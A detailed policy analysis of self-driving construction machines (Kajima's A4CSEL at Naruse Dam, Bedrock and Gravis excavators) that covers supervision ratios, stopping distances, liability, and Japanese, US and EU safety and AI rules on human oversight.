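Kajima reports no accidents with the automated work from its full introduction in 2020 to July 2024, when the article came out. This is encouraging, but four years is a short time for counting rare events. Fourteen machines could have completed at most 56 machine-years in that time. With no accidents over that period, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 19 machine-years, at the upper 95% confidence limit. The article doesn't define an accident, so it isn't clear whether two trucks scraping each other would count.

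All these results were reported by Kajima itself. MLIT's *本年度の取り組みについて*, a set of slides about trials of the ministry's safety rules, repeats the numbers of supervisors and machines, but it takes some of its material on Naruse from Kajima's website. The monthly total is probably reliable, since the client has good reason to check how much of the dam has been built. The labour savings are harder to judge because Kajima chose the baseline.

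At Naruse, an excavator trimmed the slopes at the edges of the fill, next to the self-driving machines. An operator in Odawara drove it by remote control because slopes vary too much for a standard routine. Kajima expects one operator to be able to handle several such excavators, presumably by switching between them.

Kajima also says that companies will not need to train large numbers of skilled operators, because its software will preserve their skill and companies can train supervisors instead. This may be true of spreading and rolling, but the remaining irregular jobs still need someone who can handle an excavator, which is harder by remote control. If a company stops training operators, it may eventually have nobody good enough to trim the slopes or free a stuck bulldozer. Bainbridge described the same problem in chemical plants.

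The supervisors are changing too. Until Naruse, they were Kajima employees who had helped to develop A4CSEL. On a land-development project in Sendai in 2023, a subcontractor's employee took over after a short training course. This one person directed a self-driving bulldozer and roller from Odawara, along with four trucks that had drivers. Training outsiders quickly should help the system spread. But while a developer supervising the machines easily meets Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, a newcomer meets it only if the course covered how the system fails as well as how to operate it.

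### How many machines can one person handle?

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate the number, which they call fan-out:

machines per person = 1 + (N ÷ I)

N is the average time a machine can run unattended, and I is the average time each intervention takes. If a bulldozer can run unattended for 20 minutes and each intervention takes 5 minutes, the supervisor has time to help four other machines before the first one needs attention again, and can therefore supervise five in all.

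The formula can also be used to work out N ÷ I from the number of machines per person. Three people sharing fourteen machines have 4.67 each, so N ÷ I has to be at least 3.67. Kajima doesn't publish either time, but if an intervention took three minutes, for example, each machine would have to run on its own for at least 11 minutes.

Nor is it clear that all three supervisors were at their desks together, because they worked in shifts. The answer depends heavily on this.

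| Supervisors on duty | Machines per person | Smallest N ÷ I | Unattended time, if an intervention takes 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.67 | 3.67 | 11 minutes |
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 18 minutes |
| 1 | 14 | 13 | 39 minutes |

These are minimum times, and they leave the supervisors no spare time. For three supervisors to spend only half their time intervening, each machine would have to run for 25 minutes between interventions, rather than 11. The real machines may well run for hours. The supervisors would then have plenty of time but, as Bainbridge warned, might find it hard to stay attentive.

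The formula assumes that all the machines are alike, that they need help at convenient intervals, and that the supervisor can switch between them without losing time. It also assumes that problems are independent, which is probably untrue at Naruse because the machines work in a chain. When a bulldozer stops, the trucks behind it have nowhere to unload and the rollers soon run out of material to compact, so one fault can require several decisions at once. The worst case might be a network failure that stops all fourteen machines. If each took three minutes to check and restart, three people would need 15 minutes to restart the site.

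Three people can supervise fourteen machines at the dam in large part because waiting is usually harmless there. A bulldozer can stand still on firm ground for fifteen minutes with little consequence except delay. Having three people supervise fourteen patient lifts would be reckless. Automatic alerts can save supervisors some searching for machines that need help, but they can't shorten the queue when several machines need help at once.

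### Zones and assigned roles

Japan long had no common rules for self-driving construction machines. Each contractor had to explain its safety measures to the local labour standards office and get its agreement before starting, according to an earlier MLIT briefing. In March 2024, the ministry published a standard set of measures, *自動施工における安全ルール Ver.1.0*.

The rules mainly keep people and machines apart. The contractor divides the site into zones:

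- **People-free zone.** The self-driving machines work here, and in principle nobody enters, on foot or in a vehicle.
- **Restricted zone.** This surrounds the people-free zone and has to be wide enough to contain a machine that does something unexpected. People normally stay out of it too. A strong barrier or suitable terrain can replace it.
- **Manned zone.** People drive machines here in the usual way, and self-driving or remotely driven machines normally stay out.

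Trucks with drivers sometimes have to bring material to the self-driving machines. The contractor can set up a transfer area on the boundary for these deliveries, but the drivers must stay in their cabs.

A machine that might fail to recognise a crouching surveyor is much less dangerous if no surveyors are near it. Keeping people away also helps to explain Kajima's clean record, which is better evidence of how well the fences and procedures work than of how well a bulldozer detects people.

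The rules assign duties to four parties. The maker must reduce the machine's risks to a tolerable level and explain those that remain. The seller must pass this information on. The contractor decides whether the machine suits the site, draws the zones, writes the plan for the work and for emergencies, and trains the workers. The rules also recommend that the contractor have the people-free zone monitored, and if it does, it must name a person responsible for the monitoring. The user must understand and follow the instructions.

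One company can hold several of these roles. Kajima developed A4CSEL, converts the machines, runs the site and has employed the supervisors. This makes knowledge less likely to get lost between the engineer and the person at the screen, as happened in the example of the lift and the trapped arm. But it also means that no outside buyer asks Kajima difficult questions about its system.

Every self-driving machine must have an emergency stop, preferably one that works in several ways. The rules define an emergency stop as a system that stops everything as quickly as possible without creating a new danger. If a machine loses contact with the control system, it must stop by itself with its brakes on. Someone must check that the area around it is safe before it moves again.

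The rules are weaker on sensors that detect people, since contractors are only advised to consider whether they need them. The first version of the rules also doesn't require a human check after a machine has stopped for an obstacle, and the machines at Naruse restart by themselves. An automatic restart makes sense when a truck has stopped for another truck. But if a machine has detected a person in a zone where nobody should be, the fence has already failed, and a supervisor should find out why before any machine moves again.

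MLIT tested the rules on four of its own projects, including the filling work at Naruse, and the contractors reported generally following them. The evidence comes mostly from questionnaires and interviews with those contractors, plus visits to some of the sites. The ministry also asked companies testing other machines for their views. One pointed out that each firm uses its own colours and numbers of warning lights, so few people could tell from the lights alone what every firm's machines were doing. A worker who moves between sites could easily think a machine waiting for its next task was switched off.

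These trials led to the second version of the rules. Matsuzawa and Nakane, two ministry officials, explain that it adds a risk assessment by the maker at the design stage, alongside the contractor's assessment of the site. This is an improvement because a contractor can fence off a machine but can't easily find a fault in its braking software.

### Who is liable

The L in A4CSEL stands for "liability", which Kajima considers unsettled. Izushi and Hamamoto complained in July 2024 that the government had changed traffic law and written guidelines for self-driving cars, but that construction companies were automating work without any law or manual to follow. Kajima had to write its own rules at each site. They asked for laws or guidelines, and for a system that makes clear who is responsible after an accident.

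Their article appeared four months after MLIT's rules, which addressed only part of the complaint. The rules are based on the principle that the construction company has primary responsibility for its site. But they are guidance and allow a contractor to replace any measure that doesn't suit the site with one that reduces the risk equally well. They don't settle how a court would divide the blame if a contractor followed the maker's instructions and the machine still ran over someone.

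MLIT slides quote a government reform document as saying that workplace safety law specified neither the safety duties nor the operator qualifications for remote and self-driving machines, and that some companies hesitated to use such machines as a result. A bulldozer licence is designed for a driver in the cab, so it is unclear what licence a person needs to supervise five bulldozers from another prefecture.

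In June 2025, the Cabinet told the labour ministry to set up an expert panel on the question and then to put the duties and qualifications into law. The panel's interim report, dated 29 June 2026, sorts unmanned machines into four groups by their surroundings and by how people or software control them. It also has a chapter on who must take the safety measures. Separating machines by their surroundings is sensible, because a roller in a fenced valley needs very different supervision from the same roller on a city street.

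Automated construction is still rare in Japan but is spreading. MLIT's *「i-Construction 2.0」の２年目（2025 年度）の取組成果をまとめました* (2026) counts nine automated projects among the ministry's own works in the 2025 financial year, up from four the year before. Remotely controlled projects rose from 21 to 41. The figures exclude private and local government projects.

Three of the four automated projects in the first year were dams. In the second year, only one of the nine was, and MLIT lists most of the others as river and road works. Smaller regional firms have also started to use the machines. One of these firms, working on a beach in Komatsu, automated the repetitive hauling but not the digging, as at Naruse. An operator loaded sand with a remotely controlled excavator, and a self-driving truck carried it away and tipped it out.

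## Excavators with nobody in the cab in Texas and Nevada

At Naruse Dam, fences and zones kept people away from the self-driving machines. Bedrock Robotics, a San Francisco company founded in 2024 by former engineers of the robotaxi firm Waymo, says its excavators can work without barriers among people and trucks on ordinary building sites. On 17 August 2026, it announced that the excavators were digging in Texas and Nevada with nobody in the cab.

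### From a supervised dig to an empty cab

Bedrock fits a kit to standard excavators. Equipment World's *Bedrock Robotics Deploys Industry's Largest Supervised Autonomous Excavator Test* lists laser scanners, GPS, motion sensors and eight cameras on a rack above the cab, with a computer inside. On the company's first big job, a 130-acre factory site in Phoenix, Arizona, the excavators worked under human supervision and loaded trucks driven by people. By November 2025 they had moved more than 65,000 cubic yards (about 50,000 cubic metres) of earth and rock.

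In ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*, Dan Green, a senior project manager at the contractor, Sundt Construction, said Sundt planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards on the job and that Bedrock's machines were "about 10% of our utilization". Sundt helps Bedrock develop the technology, so Green isn't neutral, but he is in a good position to know who moved the earth.

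In February 2026, Bedrock's chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, said the system was "ready to go". According to the Association for Advancing Automation's *Bedrock Robotics Excavator*, it still needed a human supervisor, and Bedrock was validating the software that detects obstacles and avoids collisions. Six months later, the excavators were operating with nobody in the cab.

*Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) lists three projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt, a Texas site with Champion Site Prep, and a 1.2-million-cubic-yard job with Zachry Construction. The machines do rough work, such as clearing ground and digging out high places to fill low ones. Bedrock sells its kit as an add-on for excavators contractors already own, but in August it was using only new machines it had fitted out and tested itself.

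Customers have been paying for work by autonomous excavators since mid-August, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). One customer, the contractor Haydon, plans to try the machines on trenches, which must be dug more precisely than a rough cut.

### The contractors' case, and the operators'

Green says the hard part is keeping experienced operators interested through months of loading trucks in remote places. His colleague Eric Cylwik said the task at Phoenix was nearly identical "12 hours a day, seven days a week". Both want their operators to do the more difficult digging instead.

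The figures on the labour shortage are less impressive than they look. Oitzman reports, citing Bedrock, that 20% of construction workers are over 55 and that more than 40% of the industry will retire within five years. These figures are hard to reconcile, since at least half of those retiring would have to be 55 or younger. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* cites a September 2026 survey in which 42% of contractors blamed labour shortages for project delays, but 37% had cut their workforce by at least 5%. Some places probably do lack good excavator operators, but the survey can't show how large that shortage is because it covers every building trade.

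Construction workers make up 7.5% of the American workforce and 20% of workplace deaths, about three times the death rate of other workers. But removing the driver from an excavator mainly protects the driver, who already has the protection of the cab's steel frame. A labourer on foot beside the excavator is safer only if the software is better than a driver at noticing people.

The International Union of Operating Engineers, which represents many American excavator operators, formed a training partnership with Built Robotics to teach its members to run robotic excavators. The company's machines have dug trenches for solar farms in Texas. The partnership gives the union a claim to the supervising jobs, but that claim is weaker if the person who responds to an excavator's alerts works for the software company in another state.

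A reader commenting on *Bedrock Robotics announces autonomous excavation milestone* (Oitzman, 2025) rejected the claim of a shortage. He wrote that operating engineers are among the best-paid people in construction and that the real motive was profit. Contractors plainly hope to save money, but that doesn't make Green wrong about the boredom, which better shifts might also relieve.

### What the site manager decides and what the model decides

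The contractor's site manager sets the initial plan. Bedrock's learned model then perceives the surroundings, plans the movements and carries out the dig. People still drive the trucks. Bedrock wants excavators, bulldozers and trucks to eventually organise whole jobs among themselves, which would let software direct much of the work, as Kajima has done with A4CSEL.

Boris Sofman, Bedrock's chief executive, told Oitzman in 2025 that no engineer had written software instructions for operating an excavator. The model learns from large amounts of data to imitate the best operators. It produces a path through space for the tracks, body, arm and bucket, roughly as a language model produces words. Engineers choose the data and the "cost functions", the formulas that score how bad each error is.

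Experienced Sundt operators helped teach the machine. Green likes that it combines the knowledge of several people, but it could also combine their bad habits. If several of them tended to swing a full bucket over a truck's cab, the model might learn to do the same, and a site manager couldn't find the habit in a written rule. The union could reasonably ask for operators to be paid for this teaching, since it helps automate part of their own job.

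### People and trucks near the bucket

Sofman told Construction Dive that the sensors cover every direction, that the machines run only in approved conditions, and that they stop if the system detects a fault. They also stop when a person or unauthorised object comes too close. Building Design+Construction's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites* reports the company's claim that no barriers are needed. Once the area is clear, the excavator restarts without anyone's approval.

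"Too close" has to be quite far away. Suppose the bucket is 10 metres from the centre of the machine, which is turning at six revolutions a minute. The bucket is then moving at 6.3 metres per second. If the software takes half a second to react and the brakes take another second to stop the swing evenly, the calculation is:

- distance before braking: 6.3 × 0.5 = 3.1 metres
- distance while braking: 6.3 ÷ 2 × 1 = 3.1 metres
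- distance a person walks towards the bucket meanwhile, at 1.5 metres per second: 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.3 metres

The machine would have to react when the person was still about 8.5 metres from the bucket. A real excavator may stop faster or slower, but a surveyor who steps out from behind a heap of soil three metres away is in danger either way, because sensors on a cab roof can't detect someone behind the heap.

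The objection to automatic restarts at Naruse applies here too, at least when the machine has stopped for a person. Bedrock presumably avoids having somebody check before each restart because that would cause many interruptions on a busy site, but a site where the machine stops for people that often needs a fence.

The supervised work moved 65,000 cubic yards, which shows that the model can dig, but even with a year of testing it shows much less about how reliably the model notices a labourer on foot. In 2025 Sofman was still citing geofencing, a virtual boundary around the machine's working area, as a protection that kept people and machines apart. Truck drivers came close, but they were inside their cabs.

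Bedrock doesn't appear to have published the figures that would settle the matter.

| Bedrock's statement | Figures that would test it |
|---|---|
| The excavator stops when a person gets too close | Stopping distances, missed detections, near misses and injuries per operating hour |
| Remote intervention is rare | Interventions per machine-hour, and how long each one takes |
| Productivity is approaching a human operator's | Cubic yards per shift on comparable work, counting anything that had to be redone |
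| Supervised testing showed the machines were ready | Hours tested, and how often the supervisor had to take over |

The Rundown points out that the large volumes of earth in the announcement are totals for whole projects, and that Bedrock hasn't established how much of it its machines moved. The contractors' decision to pay is some outside evidence that the machines are useful, but not evidence about rare accidents, which a few months on a handful of sites would be unlikely to reveal.

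### Watching a machine and waiting for its call

Peterson says the system checks whether it is making progress and will "call home if it gets stuck". He says there is then "a process for managing that", but didn't explain it. At Waymo, where he and Sofman used to work, remote staff can choose a lane or propose a path while the car steers itself, according to Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*. Bedrock may do something similar.

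The excavator digs without waiting for approval, although the company calls this having a person in the loop. The remote helper is on call, and is really on the loop only when she is watching.

Someone who watches continuously can notice a problem that the software has missed, though Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention makes this unreliable. An on-call supervisor can do other work but depends on the software to detect problems. The software can raise an alert when the bucket jams against a boulder, because progress stops. But if the site manager has entered last month's survey, the excavator may dig in the wrong place while appearing to make good progress, as the simulated robot did in the wrong tunnel.

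For the same reason, a low number of calls is ambiguous. Suppose two excavators each get into trouble ten times in a month, and each calls whenever its software detects a problem. If the first detects nine of its problems and the second detects three, the second looks three times as reliable judged by its calls, but it has had seven problems that nobody heard about, compared with one for the first. To tell the machines apart, somebody would have to review recordings from periods without calls and count the problems the software missed.

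Bedrock Robotics' *Advanced Autonomy for the Built World* advertises that the system "works around problems". A contractor wants that when the obstacle is a boulder, but if it is an unmarked gas pipe, the excavator should stop and call someone.

### Gravis and the worker with the tablet

Gravis Robotics, a Swiss company, also adds sensors and software to ordinary excavators, but the person who starts the job has a more visible role. Equipment World's *Watch Develon's New 27-Ton Excavator Run Autonomously With Gravis Robotics Kit* (2026) describes an operator outlining the area on a tablet and pressing play. The software plans the work. The screen then shows the machine from above, the bucket's position, and the height difference between the current ground and the target.

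In June 2026, MHW Magazine's *Real-X excavator marks major step towards autonomous construction* reported on one of these machines at a former quarry in Tuggen, Switzerland. The site manager, Gabriel Hasler, had assigned it to dig a trench 300 metres long, six wide and three deep. A technical supervisor oversees the work. It takes place on the construction company's private land because the rules for public places are unclear.

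An operator watching the height display has a decent chance of spotting a misplaced trench, even if the software has not detected the error. Gravis also offers remote supervision over video, and Koetsier, in *Excavators, Meet AI*, mentions a joystick and pedals that plug into the tablet for manual control. Gravis's chief executive told Fortune (2025) that the technology keeps humans in control and that young people like working with a tablet.

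This advantage depends on how contractors use the system. Gravis says operators can step away and supervise whole fleets, according to The Robot Report. Someone supervising six machines on a screen can't study six height displays at once and will come to rely on alerts, much as Bedrock's remote helper does.

Workers on foot also need a way to stop the machine. EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, describes a robotic trenching excavator that a person has to start, with wired and wireless emergency stops around the site. Trade press accounts of Bedrock's machines describe automatic stops but no such buttons, which labourers should have if they don't already.

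### What a person nearby can prevent

The best American records of accidents with heavy remote-controlled machines come from underground coal mines. Operators there walk alongside continuous mining machines, which cut coal with a rotating drum, and drive them with a control box. Between 1984 and 2014 these machines killed more than 30 miners by crushing or pinning them, according to the Mine Safety and Health Administration, which investigates mining deaths. Many of the dead were operators who were holding the stop control. The agency's investigators repeatedly found that the victim had been standing between the machine and the tunnel wall.

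In 2015 the agency decided that vigilance wasn't enough. It required most of these machines to have a system that stops them before they touch a miner and keeps them from moving if the system is faulty. Someone has to check the system every shift.

An excavator on open ground leaves people more room to escape than a coal tunnel does. Operators of remotely controlled demolition machines are in a situation more like the miners', since they also often stand beside the machine with a control box, sometimes in a small room. National statistics contain little information about self-driving excavators. Larry Layne of the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health found 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces from 1992 to 2017, but most involved stationary robots.

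A person near an excavator can keep others away before it starts, or press a stop button when somebody walks towards it. She can't outrun a bucket that is three metres away and moving at six metres per second. She also can't tell whether the software has detected her. On an ordinary site, labourers make eye contact with the driver before they approach, which they can't do when the cab is empty. A light that showed when the machine had detected someone would help, provided people didn't come to trust it too much.

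Marea de Koning, a researcher at Tampere University in Finland, says of automated heavy machinery: "Automation doesn't remove the risk. It just moves it." Her team has proposed a safety system that keeps a person ready to intervene quickly. At the speeds in the excavator example, the automatic stop still has to act before the person does.

### Which workplace rules apply

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces federal workplace rules in Texas. Nevada has its own agency, whose rules must be at least as effective as OSHA's. OSHA has no specific standard for robots, so the rules written for excavators with drivers also apply to those with empty cabs.

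Some of these rules work just as well without a driver. Employers must keep workers out from under loads that digging equipment is handling, and a competent person must inspect a trench every day that people work in it. Other rules are harder to apply because they assume that someone is operating the machine. When a machine works beside an excavation and "the operator" has no clear view of the edge, the contractor must use barricades, signals or something similar. If nobody is in the cab, it is unclear whether the operator is the site manager, the remote helper or nobody. The same question arises with the rule that only employees with suitable training or experience may operate machinery.

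Where no specific standard covers a hazard, OSHA can use the general duty clause of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act. The clause requires employers to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. A self-driving excavator that doesn't detect people would seem to be such a hazard.

Several companies usually share a building site, and OSHA's policy lets it cite more than one of them for breaking a specific standard, including the company that created a hazard and the one in charge of the site. Under the general duty clause, however, it can cite only an employer whose own workers were exposed. OSHA has no robot standard, so if a Bedrock machine hit a Sundt labourer because of a software fault, the agency might be able to cite Sundt but not Bedrock. A standard for self-driving machines, like the one for coal mines, could set a required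 stopping performance for inspectors to measure.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Elish's main cases were Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which public accounts focused more on the operators and pilots than on the systems that had confused them.

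A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows the strength and the limits of the idea. An Uber test car driving itself killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but that the software never correctly predicted where she was going. They blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, and criticised Uber for assessing safety and supervising its drivers poorly. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors didn't charge Uber. She was at fault, but Uber had given her the job of watching a car drive itself, which people are known to do badly.

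If one of Bedrock's excavators hit a surveyor kneeling behind a heap of soil, and its software had never detected him, there would be no driver to blame.

The site manager is the person most likely to be blamed for an accident he had little control over. He set the dig plan, his name is on the paperwork, and he was probably nearby. But he couldn't change how the software detects people, and the maker had told him that barriers were unnecessary. He would deserve part of the blame if he had sent the surveyor there knowing that the heap hid that spot from the sensors.

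If the excavator never called the remote helper, she had no control over it and would be hard to blame. Her position is much worse if it had called five minutes earlier about an obstacle and she had told it to continue. The log would then contain her decision, perhaps made in seconds from a poor picture, and that decision would look like the cause.

The contractor hired the machine, scheduled the survey next to it, and could have put up a fence whatever the brochure said. Holding the contractor responsible is therefore fair, although it also relied on safety claims that it couldn't easily check.

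The software maker had the most control over whether the excavator detected the surveyor, but it might escape a citation under the general duty clause. A civil court could still hold it liable. Workers' compensation laws usually prevent an injured employee from suing his employer, but not a manufacturer. To win, he would need to show what the sensors recorded and what the model did with that data, and the maker is likely to hold those records. Contractors should insist on a right to copies before the first machine arrives.

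## What European law requires of human supervision

OSHA has no standard for excavators that run without an operator in the cab, but the European Union will soon have rules that come close to one. From 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will specify what the supervisor of a self-driving machine must be able to see and do. It mainly binds manufacturers, who must meet its safety requirements before they sell a machine. Member states can add rules to protect the people who use the machines.

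A second law, the AI Act of 2024, has an article on human oversight of high-risk AI. But since an amendment in July 2026, most of the act no longer applies directly to machinery.

### What the supervisor can see and command

The Machinery Regulation's rules on supervision cover "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines that can operate safely within a working area without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, these machines must have a "supervisory function" that lets a remote supervisor receive information from the machine and give it a few commands.

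The information must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation, movement and position. It must also alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations, current or imminent, that need her intervention. She can order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position. The function must accept these orders only while she can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and while its protective devices work.

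Read literally, that last condition would block the supervisor's stop command when a camera fails, which can't be what the legislators wanted. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by having the machine stop automatically when the video feed is lost.

The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off. But the regulation defines this function as "non permanent" surveillance, so nobody has to watch the machine all the time.

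Waymo's remote staff can propose a path to a stuck car, but the supervisory function's short list of orders wouldn't let a European supervisor do the same for an excavator. To steer the excavator round a boulder, she would presumably have to switch to remote control, which would make her its "driver" under the regulation. A remotely driven machine must stop immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if an expected signal doesn't arrive in time.

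The control system must also perform the safety functions without relying on the supervisor, even after she has given an order. Her "start" command therefore shouldn't override a sensor that has detected a surveyor. This is appropriate for a machine whose bucket moves at six metres per second.

The alerts cover only problems that the software detects, so an excavator working from an outdated survey might not trigger one. The supervisor could spot the mistake on her screen, but the regulation requires makers to avoid monitoring that needs long concentration, so she will probably look only when an alert sounds. The regulation sets no limit on how many machines one supervisor may oversee.

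### Control systems that learn

The European Union's regulation has extra requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The control system must not take the machine beyond its "defined task and movement space". The maker sets the limits of the safety functions in a risk assessment, which must also cover foreseeable changes in the machine's behaviour. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning. It must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe.

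An excavator could therefore learn to fill its bucket faster in wet clay, but it could not treat a lack of collisions as a reason to work closer to labourers.

Software that performs safety functions must record its safety-related decisions, and these records must be kept for a year. A log of interventions and new safety-software versions must cover five years. Both exist only to show a national authority, on request, that the machine complies, so the regulation gives an injured surveyor no right to see them. He may have a better chance of seeing them under the EU's revised product liability directive, which applies from 9 December 2026 and lets courts order a maker to disclose evidence.

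Makers can assess most kinds of machine themselves, but an independent body has to take part in the assessment if self-evolving software that uses machine learning performs a safety function. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a model that learned from human operators but stopped learning before the maker sold it.

### The AI Act's overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

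- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or something similar.

A maker can build and test a stop button much more easily than it can design a robot that keeps supervisors from relying on it too much, and a printed warning won't keep them alert during a quiet night shift.

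Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before introducing it at their workplace. Authority matters because supervisors may not halt a shift if they expect to get into trouble for it.

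A robot that contains AI counts as high-risk only if it meets further conditions. One route is through product law, where the AI must be a safety component or a product itself, and the relevant law must require an outside check. An excavator that relies on self-evolving software to detect people would qualify. One that uses AI only to plan its digging and a conventional scanner to stop for people probably wouldn't. A remotely driven fire robot without AI would not qualify.

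The other route is a list of sensitive uses. It includes software that sets priorities for dispatching emergency services, so a European version of Caltech's wildfire platform might count. It also includes software that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, so the program that chose who should repair the nursing robot IONA might count too. A companion robot that reads emotions from a resident's face would probably also be on the list, though detecting pain doesn't count as reading emotions.

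The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, also describes the change as removing machinery from the AI Act's technical obligations.

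The Commission doesn't have to carry over Article 26 of the AI Act. The maker of a high-risk excavator will have to make competent oversight possible, but the Act won't require the contractor to appoint a competent overseer. Other EU law partly fills this gap by requiring employers to train people who use work equipment, but it would have been better to keep the duty.

### When the rules apply

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
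|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, most provisions | 14 January 2027 | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk uses such as emergency dispatch | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

The six-day change to the Machinery Regulation corrected a miscalculation, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which lists the amendments up to July 2026.

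Older designs will stay in use for a long time. Dealers can keep selling machines that makers placed on the market before 20 January 2027 under the previous law. The AI Act has a broader exemption. A maker that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk model before the Act's rules start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

### ISO 13482 and the humanoid gap

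The Machinery Regulation sets goals, such as stopping quickly without creating new risks, and technical standards supply the engineering detail. The main standard for service robots is ISO 13482, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2014.

The 2014 edition distinguishes an emergency stop, which a person triggers, from a protective stop, which the robot triggers when it detects a hazard. It also treats limits on speed and force as safety functions, so the control system has to enforce them reliably. The maker determines suitable limits through a risk assessment, since a robot that hands someone a cup needs different limits from one that supports a person's weight.

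ISO's revised *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers personal and commercial robots but not industrial or medical ones. It bases its requirements on the conditions in which robots and people touch. ISO registered the final draft for approval in July 2025 but had not published the standard by June 2026. The European version of an earlier draft, CEN's *Robotics* (2024), has no requirements for robots that carry people.

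Humanoids fit these standards badly. The engineering association IEEE (2025) points out that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stand stably by themselves, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. Cutting the power makes many robots safe, but it may make a humanoid fall on someone. The Machinery Regulation allows a stop that leaves the power on, provided the machine monitors and maintains its stopped state. A humanoid would probably need that kind of stop, at least until it had sat down.

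ISO is preparing a standard for self-balancing robots, but only for industrial sites. According to the British standards body BSI, existing industrial standards don't address these robots' hazards. The new standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, has reached the committee-draft stage. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, says development began in July 2025 and should take three years. Home humanoids may go on sale well before a standard addresses the risks of how they balance.

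ISO is also drafting safety rules common to industrial and service robots, but they exclude lifting or transporting people.

### A lift, a humanoid and an excavator

Suppose a German nursing home buys a motorised lift like the Hug. Companies often sell patient lifts in Europe as medical devices, but machinery requirements still apply where they address a hazard more specifically than the medical device rules do. The lift's controls must normally be hold-to-run, so the movement stops when the caregiver lets go. The resident must not drop or sink dangerously when that happens or when the power fails.

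The European Union generally requires that people on a lifting machine be able to control its upward and downward movement, and that their controls override all others except emergency stops. An elderly resident with weak legs would therefore have a switch that overrides the caregiver's button, which may give her more control than most lifts do.

The rule allows other arrangements where safety requires them. A maker could reasonably argue against giving a confused resident an "up" button because she might press it at the wrong moment, but that argument is much weaker for a stop button.

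A simple lift isn't high-risk AI. A robot that used learned software to detect falls and fire airbags might be, if medical-device law required an outside check. The AI Act would then apply directly from August 2028, and Article 26 would require a nursing home to appoint a competent overseer for its robot. A contractor with a far more powerful excavator would have no such duty under the act.

It is unclear whether the Machinery Regulation applies to a remotely driven home humanoid such as NEO. The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU electrical or radio-equipment law. A humanoid that loads the dishwasher may count as a household appliance, though that would be an odd description of one sold to help old people out of chairs. If the robot is excluded, the electrical and radio laws would still require it to be safe, but they lack the regulation's detailed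 rules on remote driving.

If the Machinery Regulation applies, the 1X employee in the headset is the driver. The robot must respond only to the intended control units and stop if the connection fails, without dropping what it is holding. Using one control position must lock out the others, except for stop controls, so an owner and a 1X employee couldn't both drive it at once. The rules don't specify who in the household has to agree to the session. Article 26 wouldn't impose duties on the family either, because it doesn't cover private, non-professional use.

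The rules fit the excavator best. It must either work in an enclosed, protected zone or have devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, and the risk assessment may require both, whereas Japan's guidelines rely much more on zones. Bedrock's machines could therefore work without barriers in Europe, but only if the company could show that detection was enough. If detection relied on self-evolving software, an independent body would have to examine that software. The body could see evidence missing from Bedrock's public statements, but contractors and labourers might never see it.

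An excavator in automatic mode is allowed to restart without anyone's approval if this isn't dangerous. Fitting a self-driving kit to an older excavator may count as a "substantial modification". If it does, whoever fits the kit, such as a contractor, takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, possibly without realising it.

### Jobs and priorities

The two laws cover stopping and supervision in detail but barely touch the choice and order of jobs.

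| Decision | What the laws require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| What job the robot does | The maker defines the intended use and, for a learning machine, its task and movement space | Who chooses a job within those limits |
| In what order | Oversight of some software that dispatches emergency crews or allocates work to people | Whose job the robot does first |
| How it moves | Safe controls, and detection of people or a protected zone | How much a person steers |
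| When it stops | Stop controls, automatic stops, and priority for stopping over starting | Who must be watching, in most cases |

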